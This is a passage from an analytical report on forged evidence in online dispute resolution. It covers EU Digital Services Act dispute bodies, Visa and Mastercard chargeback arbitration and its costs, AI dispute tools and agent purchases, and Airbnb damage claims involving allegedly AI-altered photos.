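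Eder and colleagues give two measures of outcomes. The first is the share of cases in which the platform ended up treating the content as User Rights had recommended, which was 64.9 percent overall, close to 90 percent at TikTok and about 13 percent at Meta. This measure includes cases where User Rights agreed with the platform, which then had nothing to do, and cases the platform corrected at the start. The second measure, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to file a complaint, is how often complainants got what they wanted. This was 69 percent at TikTok, 53 percent at LinkedIn and under 7 percent at Meta.

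Reports from the other bodies also show low compliance, especially by Meta. In Hungary, where 78 of the 86 requests concerned Meta, the board made 46 recommendations and received a positive response to two. Appeals Centre Europe sent the platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three campaigning organisations' cases and knows of only a handful that they carried out. HateAid had more success. In every HateAid case it closed, User Rights agreed that the reported posts were illegal, and 73 percent of the posts came down. Instagram carried out every ruling that User Rights gave HateAid in 2024, so technical inability alone cannot explain Meta's later record.

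Some users get a result before any ruling. User Rights first sends the complainant's explanation to the platform and asks it to reconsider, and platforms conceded at this stage in 35.8 percent of completed cases. One platform did so in more than half of its cases and another in about 2 percent. The Slovak body settled 16 of its 165 concluded cases this way.

### Could a dispute body expose a forged certificate?

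A dispute body would have to obtain the certificate that the rival used against the cup seller and check it against the public register of designs to find out that it was forged. The Commission's account of Article 21 does not suggest that bodies are barred from doing this, but the procedures the bodies describe do not include it.

Appeals Centre Europe asks for the disputed content and compares it with the platform's policy. In the cup seller's case, that content would be her listing, which is genuine. The centre would not take her case because it does not cover marketplaces. On the networks it does cover, it refuses disputes about impersonation, hacked accounts and copyright. The post alone rarely settles these disputes because they depend on who somebody is, who was logged in, or who made a work, so somebody would have to look for evidence elsewhere.

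RTR's procedure would suit her better, if she can write German. RTR asks the platform for a detailed response, passes it on to the user, and lets her comment before it drafts a decision. To justify its decision, the marketplace might attach or describe the certificate, and she could then look up the number. But RTR decides on the facts as the two parties present them, so she would have to find the independent evidence. Her rival, the only person certain to know about the forgery, takes no part.

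Many users tell RTR that a platform gave no reasons or inadequate ones, and RTR acknowledges that it cannot always tell whether the platform broke its duty or the user left something out, knowingly or not. In other cases, a platform told RTR during the proceedings that a suspension was correct but that the notice had given the wrong ground, for example spam or impersonation when the real objection was hate speech. By then, the user may have spent weeks collecting evidence against an accusation the platform no longer makes. According to Eder and colleagues, the Slovak body complained that brief, standardised submissions weakened the factual basis of its decisions.

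Hacking is a good test case because the platform wrongly believes that the account holder wrote what the hacker posted. RTR received many of these complaints. Typically, a stranger had taken over an account and broken the rules, and the platform closed the account just after its owner had recovered it. A reviewer who looks only at the offending post will agree that it broke the rules. Login records might show that someone else wrote it, but the platform controls those records. Hungary's body declined to consider these cases, saying it could not identify a distinct decision for the user to challenge.

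Fake reviews raise a similar difficulty. Most of RTR's Google cases concern Google Maps reviews, mainly of restaurants and service providers, and people often ask RTR to get a review removed because they say it is untrue. Other users complain that a platform deleted their honest review as defamatory. RTR describes several of these deleted reviews as factual accounts of real events but does not explain how it established that. A dated receipt would help to show that a reviewer had visited the restaurant, though a reviewer could forge one.

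No published decision by any of the nine bodies appears to have depended on whether evidence supplied by a party was authentic. The closest case is a ruling by Appeals Centre Europe on a TikTok video in which a newsreader announced Russian missile launches against Ukraine. Somebody had added an artificial voice and used AI to match the presenter's lips to it. International Media Support, a media development charity, asked for the video to be removed in March 2026. The centre agreed that the video broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content, but it was still online in mid-April.

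That case was much easier than the cup seller's. The reviewers could see the forgery in the video, and TikTok's rules banned the manipulation itself, so they did not have to establish any facts outside the video. A forged certificate, by contrast, looks genuine, and reviewers do not see it unless someone asks for it from the platform's case file.

The early stage at User Rights, where the platform hears the complainant's explanation and can reverse its decision, may be a better model for exposing false evidence than a ruling. In a similar step elsewhere, a seller could send the marketplace an extract from the register and ask it to check the certificate number. The marketplace has the certificate and could do this in minutes. The step would help only if she has guessed what is in the forged document and the marketplace reads her explanation.

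### The platforms' objections and the talks

Platforms have given several reasons for not sending material. In October 2025 a YouTube spokesperson said that Appeals Centre Europe lacked the privacy safeguards YouTube needed before sharing users' data (Columbia Gorge News, 2025). The two have since reached a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has sent its first posts. This suggests that the privacy objection was real and could be resolved.

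Finding the disputed content is a harder problem. Platforms sometimes tell the centre that they cannot locate the post behind a suspension, or they send something else, such as the user's profile biography. The centre replies that its users have already supplied every detail the platforms agreed was necessary. Eder and colleagues are more sympathetic, describing platforms whose separate internal systems make it hard to trace a moderation decision from start to finish or compile an account's history of offences. This explanation fits suspensions for repeated breaches, which have no single post behind them. It is less convincing when a platform has removed one identifiable post and still fails to produce it, as happened in about two-thirds of the centre's decisions on removals.

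Some platforms also dispute the scope of Article 21. YouTube maintains that comments fall outside the Act, and others have argued that a suspension for repeatedly sharing offending posts is not covered, which Appeals Centre Europe calls incorrect. Cost is another complaint, and Freshfields expects some platforms to challenge the bodies' invoices in court. It also points out that platforms must deal with bodies that use different languages, formats and procedural rules, without knowing how many cases will come. Some bodies check only whether the platform applied the law or its policy correctly, while others also consider fair process and fundamental rights, so one body could uphold a removal that another would reject.

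The bodies answer that a non-binding decision still creates duties. Hughes argues that good faith means a platform should consider each ruling and tell both the body and the user whether it will comply. The Act also lists carrying out these rulings as one way very large platforms can reduce the risks they pose to society. Platforms must publish how many disputes they had, how these ended and what share of rulings they carried out. Eder and colleagues suggest regulators could look into any mismatch with the bodies' own figures. HateAid has already found one such mismatch. X reported that it had received no proceedings from dispute bodies between October 2024 and March 2025, although HateAid had brought two against it in that period and ADROIT said it had forwarded its case to X.

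*The New Era of Online Platform Dispute Settlement* (2026) compares Article 21 with the EU's older system for consumer disputes and warns that it could repeat that system's failings, including the imbalance of power between users and companies and the low value of many claims. It calls for common procedural standards and stronger incentives for platforms to comply. In January 2026, Arimont asked the Commission whether it would set minimum standards on time limits, giving reasons and compliance.

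The national regulators have started talks with platforms, dispute bodies and the Commission on best practices. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the aim is a set of non-binding guidelines that answer practical questions and help everyone apply Article 21 in the same way. The work was still under way in June 2026. Hughes wanted it to lead quickly to a way of reviewing suspended accounts. Appeals Centre Europe maintains that platforms must already give it the content in every eligible case, whatever the talks produce.

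## Card chargebacks and network arbitration

Visa and Mastercard can enforce their own dispute rulings, whereas a dispute body under the Digital Services Act can find that a platform was wrong but cannot make it pay. The card networks carry money between the issuer (the cardholder's bank) and the acquirer (the bank or payment firm that collects card payments for a merchant). If a network decides that the merchant's side must bear a loss, it debits the acquirer, and the acquirer debits the merchant. Visa (2026) counted 106 million disputes on its network in 2025, 35 percent more than in 2019.

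The cup seller also has her own website, where a set of four cups costs $80. A buyer pays for a set by card. Three weeks later he tells his bank that the cups arrived broken and sends it a photo he made with AI. He has never written to her about it.

### From the first chargeback to the appeal

Only the issuer can start a chargeback. Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023) lists the permitted grounds, which include defective goods. Mastercard asks the issuer for a written description of the dispute and any supporting documents. Visa cardholders typically have 120 days to complain, and up to 540 in some cases, according to Chargeflow, a company that fights chargebacks for merchants.

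Mastercard may alert the seller before the formal process begins, so that she can refund the buyer or send evidence, as ServiceNow's *Chargeback in Mastercard transaction disputes* describes. If that doesn't settle the dispute, the network credits the issuer and debits the acquirer, which takes the $80 from the seller's account before anyone has ruled on the claim.

She can accept the loss, or her acquirer can return the charge to the issuer with her documents. Mastercard calls this the second presentment, and merchants often call it representment. The payment firm Adyen's guide for its merchants, *Mastercard chargebacks* (2026), gives them 40 days to supply the documents. Visa (2024) gives the acquirer 30 days, but the acquirer needs some of that time itself. Chargeflow says Adyen's merchants have 18 days in Visa disputes, or 9 for payments processed locally in the US and Canada. When the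 acquirer replies, the network returns the $80 to it, and the seller has her money back for the time being.

If the reply does not satisfy the issuer, it can open pre-arbitration, a last exchange between the two banks. It has 45 days to do this at Mastercard, according to Adyen, and 30 at Visa. The acquirer then has 30 days on either network to accept or refuse the claim, and loses if it does nothing. At Mastercard, the system accepts the case on the acquirer's behalf after 30 days and moves the money, according to the network's full rulebook, the *Chargeback Guide* (2023).

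The seller may have no say at this point. Adyen, for example, decides whether to accept or decline a Mastercard pre-arbitration case, although an older version of its guide described merchants doing so too. If the acquirer declines, the issuer can ask the network to rule. The losing bank can appeal to Mastercard within 45 days, but Mastercard's Chief Franchise Officer may decline to act on the appeal. Visa also accepts appeals from banks, but sellers cannot appeal to either network themselves.

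| Stage | Who acts | Limit at Mastercard | Limit at Visa | Who holds the $80 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chargeback | Issuer | Depends on the ground | Depends on the ground | Issuer |
| Merchant's reply | Acquirer, with the seller's documents | 40 days for Adyen's merchants | 30 days | Acquirer |
| Pre-arbitration | Issuer | 45 days | 30 days | Acquirer |
| Answer to pre-arbitration | Acquirer | 30 days | 30 days | Acquirer if it refuses, issuer if it accepts or stays silent |
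| Request for arbitration | Issuer | 75 days from the merchant's reply | 10 days from the acquirer's answer | Acquirer |
| Ruling | Network | | | The winner |

If both banks use all the time they are allowed, a Visa dispute reaches the arbitrator about 100 days after the chargeback. According to Adyen's older guide, a Mastercard arbitration could then take several months.

Visa follows a different order if the buyer says he never made the purchase. It decides these fraud disputes automatically by applying its rules, as Visa (2016) explained when it announced the system. The merchant can respond only on certain grounds, for example that the buyer has dropped the dispute or already received a credit, or that she has what Visa calls compelling evidence. The issuer keeps the money meanwhile, so the acquirer has to open pre-arbitration and, if that fails, file for arbitration. In a dispute over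 broken cups, the issuer has to take both steps because the acquirer has the money.

### What the arbitrator examines

Mastercard rules on the case "as filed", assigning the loss according to the merits of the filing and the applicable rules. It also requires the banks to have processed every stage properly, so an issuer that skipped a compulsory pre-arbitration or filed too late will lose, regardless of the condition of the goods.

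In arbitration, Mastercard ignores any information that a bank should have provided at an earlier stage and didn't. The acquirer still has 10 days after the issuer files to send a rebuttal to the filing, with documents. *Mastercard Chargeback Arbitration*, by Chargebacks911, a company that sells chargeback services, describes the rule more simply as allowing no new information at arbitration. On appeal, Mastercard considers new facts only if the Chief Franchise Officer asks for them.

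These limits matter to a seller who discovers a forgery late. If she notices within her 40 days that the cups in the photo have the wrong handles, she can say so in her reply. If she finds the same photo on another website two months later, her acquirer could include it in the answer to pre-arbitration, which may rebut the issuer's documents. At arbitration she could argue that no rule had required her to supply something she did not yet have, though the arbitrator might not agree. If she finds it after the ruling, it probably won't help her. She also depends on her acquirer to show her the photo, because the banks exchange documents through Mastercom, a Mastercard application.

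Mastercard's rules for arbitration filings have separate procedures for illegible documents, documents that never arrived and mismatched reference numbers, but none specifically for forged documents. An issuer that suspects a forged delivery receipt would presumably have to argue that the merchant's reply was invalid. Mastercard can demand specific documents from either bank during its review, but the published review process includes no step to verify them, such as asking the courier about a receipt. A bank can also bring a "compliance case" when another bank's breach of the rules costs it money, but not where the chargeback process is available.

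This design can reasonably be defended. A network that handles millions of disputes cannot investigate claims about broken goods, and strict deadlines at least bring every case to an end. The issuer also knows its cardholder's history, including past complaints, so it is better able than the network to judge the cardholder's honesty, though it may not use this knowledge.

### When arbitration is worth the fee

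The loser in arbitration pays a fee on top of the disputed amount. Visa raised its fee from $500 to $600 in April 2025, according to Chargebacks911's *Visa Rule Changes*. Sources disagree about Mastercard's fee. Chargeflow, citing Adyen, gives $575, made up of a $25 fee for Mastercom, a $200 filing fee and a $350 administrative fee. Adyen's older guide says up to $600, and Chargebacks911's *Mastercard Chargeback Process* says $500. Mastercard's guide confirms that the final bill can include case filing fees and fees for technical violations. An appeal costs another $500, according to Chargebacks911.

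The exact figure makes little difference to the decision. Let *V* be the amount in dispute, *F* the fee and *p* the seller's chance of winning. If she concedes, she loses *V*. If she goes to arbitration, she loses *V* + *F* with probability 1 − *p* and nothing otherwise. Arbitration is therefore the better bet when

(1 − *p*)(*V* + *F*) < *V*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *V*).

| Amount in dispute | Chance needed, fee of $600 | Chance needed, fee of $500 |
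|---|---|---|
| $25 | 96% | 95% |
| $80 | 88% | 86% |
| $600 | 50% | 45% |
| $2,000 | 23% | 20% |

The seller would have to be 88 percent sure of winning for the $80 set to be worth fighting over, while a furniture shop with a $2,000 order should fight even if it expects to lose three times in four. If preparing the case costs *H*, the seller needs *p* > (*F* + *H*) / (*F* + *V*), so $40 of work on the $80 order raises the threshold to 94 percent. Once the work costs as much as the order, she gains nothing by fighting even if she is certain to win.

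The formula assumes that a refusal always leads to arbitration, but the issuer may back down. Let *q* be the chance that it files after the acquirer refuses. The expected loss from refusing is then *q*(1 − *p*)(*V* + *F*). For the $80 order, if the issuer files less than about 12 percent of the time, refusing costs less on average than conceding, even when the seller would certainly lose in arbitration. The issuer faces the same fee, so it should also be 88 percent sure of winning before it files. Both banks have reason to bluff, and few small disputes should get a ruling. ChargebackWin, an anonymous advice site, estimates that fewer than 1 percent of chargebacks reach arbitration, which fits, though I would not put much weight on the number.

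A small merchant often can't bluff about going to arbitration. At Mastercard, Adyen decides for its merchants whether to go, and Chargeflow reports that Stripe, another large payment firm, does not support arbitration at all. Merchants also can't easily spread the cost over several disputes. Visa lets a bank combine up to ten disputed payments in one case, but only if they involve the same card, merchant and ground. If Visa charges one fee per case, ten $80 claims combined would need a 43 percent chance of winning to break even, compared with 88 percent for one claim alone. This would help against a buyer who repeatedly cheats one merchant with the same card, but not against ten buyers who each do it once.

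The arbitration fee is meant to discourage weak cases on both sides, but for an $80 order it also discourages strong ones. A buyer who forges photos can therefore avoid arbitration by keeping his claims small.

### Who wins, and what it costs

*Chargebacks* (2026), a Mastercard-sponsored study by Escalent's research arm, Javelin, cites Mastercard's figure of $34 billion for card payments that buyers disputed and issuers charged back in 2025. Javelin surveyed 100 chargeback executives at US card issuers and executives at 200 US online and subscription merchants with revenue of at least $100 million, and also used data from its consumer surveys. Consumers won about nine in ten disputes, and in 75 percent of disputes they went to their bank without contacting the merchant.

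Each chargeback cost the merchants an average of $128, made up of $46 in fees to outside firms and $82 in internal costs. US banks pay only about $9 to $10 for each dispute they process, according to Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback for businesses?* (2025). Mastercard expects 359 million chargebacks worldwide in 2029, 37 percent more than in 2025, which implies about 262 million in 2025. Dividing the $34 billion by that number gives an average chargeback of $130. So a large US merchant spends about as much on handling a chargeback as the average chargeback is worth, although the comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies. The survey included no merchant nearly as small as the cup seller, who would do the paperwork herself.

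The success rate of nine in ten does not show how many of those claims were true, but we could use it to calculate the minimum number wrongly granted if we could estimate how many claims are false. If 30 percent of disputes were false, at least 20 percent of all disputes would be false claims that succeeded, because only 10 percent fail. Nobody has a reliable estimate, though. Mastercard reports that merchants' chargeback costs could reach $42 billion by 2028, "with nearly half being reported as fraudulent", which could include stolen cards as well as dishonest buyers.

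Issuers have a commercial reason to side with the cardholder. Among the issuers Javelin surveyed, 76 percent saw people use their card more after winning a dispute that did not involve fraud, and 27 percent saw them use it less after losing one. Two-thirds of consumers named an easy dispute process as one of the features they look for in a new credit card. One issuer in five does not track how many payments each cardholder disputes, and 67 percent of those said this was to avoid inconveniencing customers. This weakens the argument that issuers can be trusted to weed out dishonest claims, at least for that fifth.

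Javelin also estimates that chargebacks and requests for information could fall by 50 to 60 percent if every buyer contacted the merchant first. When buyers did so, the merchant settled the matter in 75 percent of cases, by answering a question (44 percent) or sending a refund or replacement (31 percent). The estimate is probably too high, because the buyers who contact merchants today are mostly those with a late or wrong parcel, which a merchant can put right. Someone whose card has been stolen goes to the bank, as does a buyer with a fake photo, who has nothing to gain from talking to the seller.

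The most popular improvement among both merchants and issuers was to send shipping data with the payment data. This would help when a buyer falsely claims that a parcel never arrived, but not in the cup seller's dispute.

### Evidence from earlier purchases

Visa's 2024 rules list the compelling evidence that an acquirer may send in a dispute about whether the cardholder made the purchase. For an online sale, this can be proof of delivery to an address that the card's issuer had matched to the cardholder, or a photo or email that links the cardholder to the person who received the goods. It can also be proof that the order and an earlier undisputed purchase share three or more details, such as a login, delivery address, device, email address, IP address or phone number.

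Visa introduced Compelling Evidence 3.0 in April 2023. According to ChargebackWin, it lets a merchant rebut a fraud claim by showing that the cardholder made earlier undisputed purchases from the same device, browser or IP address. Since April 2026, merchants have been able to share this evidence with the issuer through Order Insight, a Visa service that shows banks purchase details so they can clear up confusion before a dispute starts.

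Part of this evidence is independent of the merchant. The issuer's records show that the earlier purchases took place and that the cardholder paid for them without complaint, so a dishonest merchant could not easily invent them. But the device and IP address usually come from the merchant's logs, and unless the merchant sent them to the network at the time of the sale, nobody else can confirm that the same laptop placed both orders. The match can also mislead when every record is genuine. If a teenager uses a parent's card on the family computer, the order will match the parent's earlier purchases, yet the parent may be telling the truth in disputing it.

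When an acquirer sends compelling evidence, the issuer must go through it with the cardholder and explain why the cardholder still disputes the payment. This gives a real victim a chance to reply and may remind a forgetful buyer of the order, but a dishonest cardholder can just repeat the false claim.

The rules also encourage dishonest buyers to make claims that are harder to disprove. Purchase history shows who bought the cups but not whether they broke, so a buyer who expects device data to link him to the purchase can claim from the start that the goods were defective. Visa also lets an issuer change the grounds of a consumer dispute after reading the merchant's reply, provided the original dispute was valid.

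### Software that reads documents for both banks

Visa announced six new or improved dispute tools on 1 April 2026. Dispute Recovery Manager, a pilot for merchants, uses generative AI to draft replies and predicts the chance of winning. Dispute Doc Analyzer summarises the merchant's documents for the issuer's staff and picks out the key data. It also fills in the acquirer's questionnaires on the merchant's behalf. Dispute Intelligence helps staff decide cases, using predictive models that draw on Visa's global record of payments and disputes. The other three are a system for settling disputes before they become formal, a platform for managing cases on several card networks, and Order Insight.

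Javelin found that 79 percent of merchants use an outside service for chargebacks, and that many issuers are adding AI to handle more disputes without hiring more staff.

With these tools, one program could write the merchant's reply and another could summarise it for the bank. If the merchant has forged a delivery receipt, the summary will probably reproduce its date, address and signature accurately. An analyst looking at the receipt itself might notice a wrong typeface, which a table of extracted data would not show. Even that analyst would miss other flaws, such as a tracking number that the courier never issued, unless somebody asked the courier. The buyer would then lose the claim because of a forged document that no person had examined closely.

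A program trained on past disputes estimates the chance that a file will win, but a just decision depends on whether the claim is true. Forged documents that succeeded count as wins in its training data, so if forged receipts tend to win, the program will rate them highly. It may also advise an honest merchant with poor paperwork to give up. On an $80 order, even a predicted 60 percent chance of winning is a reason to concede.

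Software could also catch forgeries that people miss. An analyst reviewing one dispute sees one photo of a broken cup, but a network that compared files across disputes could find the same photo at twenty banks, or the same tracking number on receipts from two merchants. Visa has more of the data needed for this than any bank. The tools it announced do not include such a check, though it may run one elsewhere.

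### Purchases made by AI agents

AI agents that shop for their users create a new kind of dispute. If an agent orders eighty cups instead of eight, it is unclear whether the cardholder made the purchase. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms of service, reported in June 2026 that Visa had given ChatGPT access to its payment network so that AI agents could shop and pay with a user's card.

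The established grounds for a chargeback fit this case poorly. The card was not stolen, and the cardholder did tell the agent to buy something, so a fraud claim looks weak. The merchant delivered the cups that were ordered, so they are as described. Compelling evidence is also less useful, because the device and IP address behind the order may belong to the company that runs the agent. If so, they would match thousands of other customers and prove nothing about this cardholder.

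The best evidence would be the record of what the buyer told the agent to do. The AI company holds that record and is independent of both the buyer and the merchant, but it takes no part in a chargeback and may not want to admit that its agent made a mistake. The buyer could send a screenshot of his instruction instead, but he could easily edit it. Network rules for these purchases would need to settle who has to produce the record and who pays if nobody does.

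### Rights in law and rights in contract

Cardholders also have legal rights that network rules cannot take away. Under the US Fair Credit Billing Act, a credit card holder can write to the issuer within 60 days of the statement to dispute a charge for goods that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. The issuer must investigate within two billing cycles, and the cardholder need not pay the disputed sum in the meantime. US law protects debit card holders against errors and unauthorised payments, but not when goods arrive broken.

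The EU's second Payment Services Directive also covers unauthorised payments rather than bad goods. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If it doubts the customer's claim, it has to prove its case, and a record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough. A bank could therefore lose a chargeback under Compelling Evidence 3.0 and still owe its customer a refund under the directive.

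Chargeback is not a legal right in Britain, but cardholders can complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service that their bank treated them unfairly by not attempting one. If a merchant breaks the contract for a credit card purchase of more than £100 and up to £30,000, the cardholder can also claim directly against the card company under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act.

The seller has almost nothing comparable. Visa's rules govern the banks that belong to its network, and Visa refers merchants to their agreement with the acquirer. Such agreements tend to favour the acquirer. One sample clause in Law Insider's *Visa Chargebacks Clause Samples* lets the issuer take a case to arbitration "at its sole discretion" and requires the merchant to pay all the fees if the issuer wins. The payment firm Trust Payments debits the chargeback fee from merchants on the day the dispute arrives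 and adds its own administration fee, according to its *Chargeback Fee Guidance*.

A merchant who loses too many disputes can also lose her contract with her acquirer. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports that Visa treated a merchant's dispute rate as excessive above 2.2 percent in 2025 and planned to lower the limit to 1.5 percent in April 2026. In Europe and most of the Asia-Pacific region, an acquirer that ends a merchant's contract for cause must list her in a Visa database by the end of the next business day and tell her about the listing and her data protection rights. Other acquirers must check the database before they sign her up, but they may not refuse her solely because she is listed.

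A seller who loses a chargeback can still sue the buyer, because the network decides only which bank bears the loss. However, the chargeback process will not have given her any new evidence.

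## A forged damage claim on Airbnb

Damage claims on Airbnb have the same problem as the chargeback over the broken cups, because the person who reports the damage also supplies the photos. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that a host in New York had made a claim with photos that his guest believed were altered. Other outlets retold the story, and Airbnb has since rewritten its rules on evidence.

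### Seven weeks in Manhattan

An academic from London booked a one-bedroom flat in Manhattan for two and a half months in 2025 but left after seven weeks because she felt unsafe in the area. The host, an Airbnb "superhost" (a badge for highly rated hosts), then told the company she had caused more than £12,000 of damage. According to Fox Business' *Airbnb apologizes after 'superhost' allegedly used AI-doctored photos*, he sent pictures of a cracked coffee table. He also said she had stained a mattress with urine and damaged a sofa, a TV, a microwave, an air conditioner and a robot vacuum cleaner.

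She denied all of it and suspected he was punishing her for leaving early. PetaPixel's *Airbnb Host Allegedly Edited Images to Make False Damages Claim Against Guest* describes how she found slightly different cracks in two of his photos of the coffee table. She concluded that somebody had edited the photos, possibly with AI.

Airbnb reviewed the photos and told her to pay £5,314. She appealed, pointed out the differences between the two pictures, and offered a witness who had been with her at checkout and would testify under oath that the flat was clean and undamaged. By her account, Airbnb ignored her until she contacted Guardian Money, the newspaper's consumer desk. Days after the paper questioned the company, Airbnb accepted her appeal and credited her account with $580. She said she would not use the site again, and Airbnb eventually refunded the full cost of her booking.

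| Step | Sum |
|---|---|
| Host's claim | more than £12,000 ($16,000) |
| Airbnb's first decision against the guest | £5,314 ($7,082) |
| Credit when Airbnb accepted her appeal | $580 |
| Final refund of the booking | £4,269 ($5,690) |

The last sum was the price of her stay, not a return of the damages. Airbnb separately told Fox Business that it would not charge her for the reported damage. Together, these left her £9,583 better off than under the first decision. The company apologised, said her experience "fell below our usual high standards", and began a review of how it had handled the case.

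The first decision gave the host about 44 percent of what he had asked for. The reduction could equally reflect doubts about his evidence or the way Airbnb values used items. Under the current terms, Airbnb pays no more for a household item than its value after wear and age, so a reviewer can halve a claim for used furniture without doubting the photos.

### Who judged the photos to be altered

Only the guest is known to have examined the pictures and found them false. PetaPixel writes that the host "allegedly" manipulated them, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, also hedges in its headline, *Airbnb Host Reportedly Accused of Using Purportedly AI‑Altered Photos* (2025). *How your holiday rental could charge you £500 for damages*, published later by the consumer group Which?, states the use of AI as fact. None of these accounts mentions a forensic test.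 The Guardian's security expert spoke about forgery in general, describing how cheap and easy editing software has become.

Neither PetaPixel nor Fox Business carries a reply from the host. In its statement, Airbnb avoided saying whether the photos were fake, but it warned him for violating its terms and said it would remove him after another similar report. The warning suggests that Airbnb doubted his claim, since it could have placated the newspaper by paying the guest and leaving him alone. But a warning is also a mild response to a forged claim of more than £12,000, so Airbnb may not have been certain.

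Her comparison is decent evidence on its own. A real crack can look longer or fainter in different light or from a different angle, and it can spread between two photos, but it should keep its basic shape. An image editor that draws the crack twice may draw it differently each time. The differences she described are therefore much more likely if somebody edited the pictures, though how much more likely depends on how large the differences were.

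A fake crack in the table is only weak evidence that the claims for the mattress and the TV are false, just as a fake photo would not prove that the cup arrived whole. But under its *Host Damage Protection Terms* (2026), Airbnb denies all of a host's pending requests if he misrepresents anything, so one proven forgery defeats the whole claim against Airbnb. The host could still sue the guest over the mattress.

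### A person probably made the first decision

Airbnb told Fox Business that a "specialist team" reviews all the available evidence and that its decisions can be appealed. According to the April 2024 version of Airbnb's help page *Maksas iekasēšana par nodarītajiem bojājumiem* (Latvian for "charging for damage"), a member of the Community Support team decides whether the guest is responsible and whether the amount is reasonable. Airbnb's current terms let it use outside firms to process and evaluate claims. An insurer reviews claims in Washington state.

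None of these documents mentions software that decides damage claims, although software may sort them or suggest an answer. The demand for £5,314 was therefore probably not an automated decision. The Digital Services Act and the GDPR both rely on human involvement to protect people from bad automated decisions, but here a human reviewer seems to have made the original decision, accepting two disputed pictures of one table.

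### The rules for hosts

A host has 14 days after checkout to ask the guest for the money and notify Airbnb. The guest has 24 hours to respond, according to the August 2026 version of Airbnb's host page. If the guest refuses, pays only part or doesn't respond, the host has until 30 days after checkout to claim from Airbnb under Host Damage Protection, a guarantee of up to $3 million per stay.

The host must show when and how the damage happened and support the claim with receipts, photos, videos or similar proof. The host must also list each damaged item's make, model, purchase date, previous condition and cost of repair or replacement. Airbnb may inspect the property and demand to see what remains of a broken object. It may also pay for an independent investigation, but doesn't have to.

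Visiting the Manhattan flat would have cost little compared with the £12,000 claim, and could have shown whether the table was cracked at all, which another look at the photos could not. None of the press accounts mentions a visit. Airbnb has some financial reason to check, since it pays the host itself when a guest doesn't. But it also describes the guarantee as a way to build customer loyalty, and a host who has to wait for an inspector may feel less loyal.

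After the case, Airbnb introduced a new definition of "Legitimate and Verifiable Evidence", which took effect for new users on 5 February 2026 and for most existing users on 20 April. Its notice, *About the updates to our Terms* (2026), says such evidence must not include AI-generated content. The contract is worded slightly differently and requires that nobody has doctored or falsified the material, with AI or otherwise. Rental Scale-Up's *Airbnb’s April 20 Terms Update*, an article for professional hosts, calls the change a response to the Manhattan case. That is plausible, but it is the article's inference, and Airbnb's notice gives no reason for the change.

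Banning forged photos does little by itself, because a host who forges one already knows it's cheating. The more useful part of the definition covers evidence that Airbnb can't verify after reasonable efforts. Airbnb may then ask for documents from an independent third party, ask the host to capture the damage in a different way, or refuse the claim. A reviewer who doubted the coffee table claim could now ask for a live video of the table or a written estimate from a furniture restorer. These steps are optional, so a reviewer who has no doubts will not take them.

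Even a genuine photo of damage doesn't prove who caused it or when. Which? reports that Rick Hough stayed in a cottage in Monmouthshire with friends and noticed a hole in the rug, with an armchair apparently placed to hide it. After they left, the owner kept their £125 deposit and asked for another £229. They refused to pay more but never got the deposit back, because Hough couldn't prove the hole was there when they arrived.

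### What a guest can do

A guest's rights depend on where she lives. Under Airbnb's *Terms of Service* (2026), a guest outside Europe and Australia agrees that the company decides "in its sole discretion" whether a damage report is valid and may then collect the amount. The section on damage reports sets no cap and mentions no appeal, regardless of what Airbnb told Fox Business about its practice. A guest in the United States who wants to go further has to use individual arbitration or small claims court. Arbitration is confidential, so if she exposes a forgery there, the next guest the same host accuses will have no public record of it to use.

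Guests in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain have better terms. Airbnb must consider the evidence from both sides under the legal rules on burden of proof, and it bears that burden in any later dispute. It can charge no more than $500 to the guest's card and must use a debt collector or the courts to recover the rest. She can appeal through customer service and can also sue.

Which? described the same $500 limit soon after the Manhattan case, so it probably applied to the London guest. If so, Airbnb could have charged her card only $500 of the $7,082. To get the other $6,582, it would have had to pursue her and prove that she had cracked the table. But few people read the terms closely enough to know this, and a letter from a debt collector is frightening whether or not the debt is real. She told the Guardian she worried about guests who might pay "out of fear of escalation".

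The burden of proof protects guests much less on smaller claims. If a claim is for $500 or less, Airbnb can charge the full amount to the guest's card first, and the guest then has to appeal, dispute the payment with her bank or sue to get it back. Which? objects that such terms leave guests "to somehow prove their innocence". Among members who told the group that they had been falsely accused of damage at a holiday rental, 40 percent paid anyway. That figure is self-reported and covers all rental companies, and Which? doesn't say how many people it is based on.

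The other routes of appeal are narrow. Airbnb's formal complaint system, which implements the Digital Services Act, covers restrictions on content and accounts, and only residents of the European Economic Area can use it. Damage disputes go to ordinary customer service, which fits the narrow reading of the Act that would exclude refund rulings. Consumers can't count on the EU's older system of dispute bodies, since Airbnb's *Brugsvilkår* (2026), the European terms on its Danish site, disclaim any commitment to use them.

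According to the 2024 help page, a guest had 60 days to appeal, and the reviewer would consider the host's evidence and any notes from the guest's first response. The guest has 24 hours to write that response, while the host has up to two weeks to prepare. A guest who is still travelling when the request arrives may just deny the claim and only later notice that two photos don't match.

### What exposed the photos

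The appeal added no physical evidence. The guest relied on the same pictures that had led Airbnb to demand £5,314 to show that the claim was false. The file happened to include two pictures of the same object, so anyone could compare them.

The comparison was possible only because the guest saw the host's photos. Airbnb's terms promise guests notice of a damage report and a chance to respond, but do not specifically promise copies of the photos.

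The method also works only if the forger is careless. If the host sends a single picture of the table, the guest has nothing to compare, and even ten pictures would not help her if the image software kept the crack consistent from one angle to the next. She would then have only her witness, a companion whose account a sceptical reviewer could discount. Which? advises guests to take timestamped photos or videos of the whole property on arrival and departure. These would give her something to compare, although a guest could alter her photos just as a host could alter his.

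### The blocked toilet in Tasmania

A second claim with a suspicious picture became public in October 2026. Walker's *Airbnb Host Tries To Scam Guest With An AI-Created Image* (2026) covered a story from Reddit about a host and a photo of an overflowing toilet. Coverage linked the photo to SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google puts into images its AI tools make. Three days later, IBTimes UK's *Airbnb Traveller Hit With A$1,700 Damage Claim* (2026) reported that Airbnb had rejected the host's request.

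In November the Israeli news site mako reported what appears to be the same case, in which a host claimed $1,755 for a blockage and cleaning at a property in Tasmania. According to mako's *המארח ב-Airbnb דרש כסף על סתימה באסלה* (2026), a check by the broadcaster ABC found that the image was created or edited with AI and that the business details on the host's invoices matched no existing businesses.

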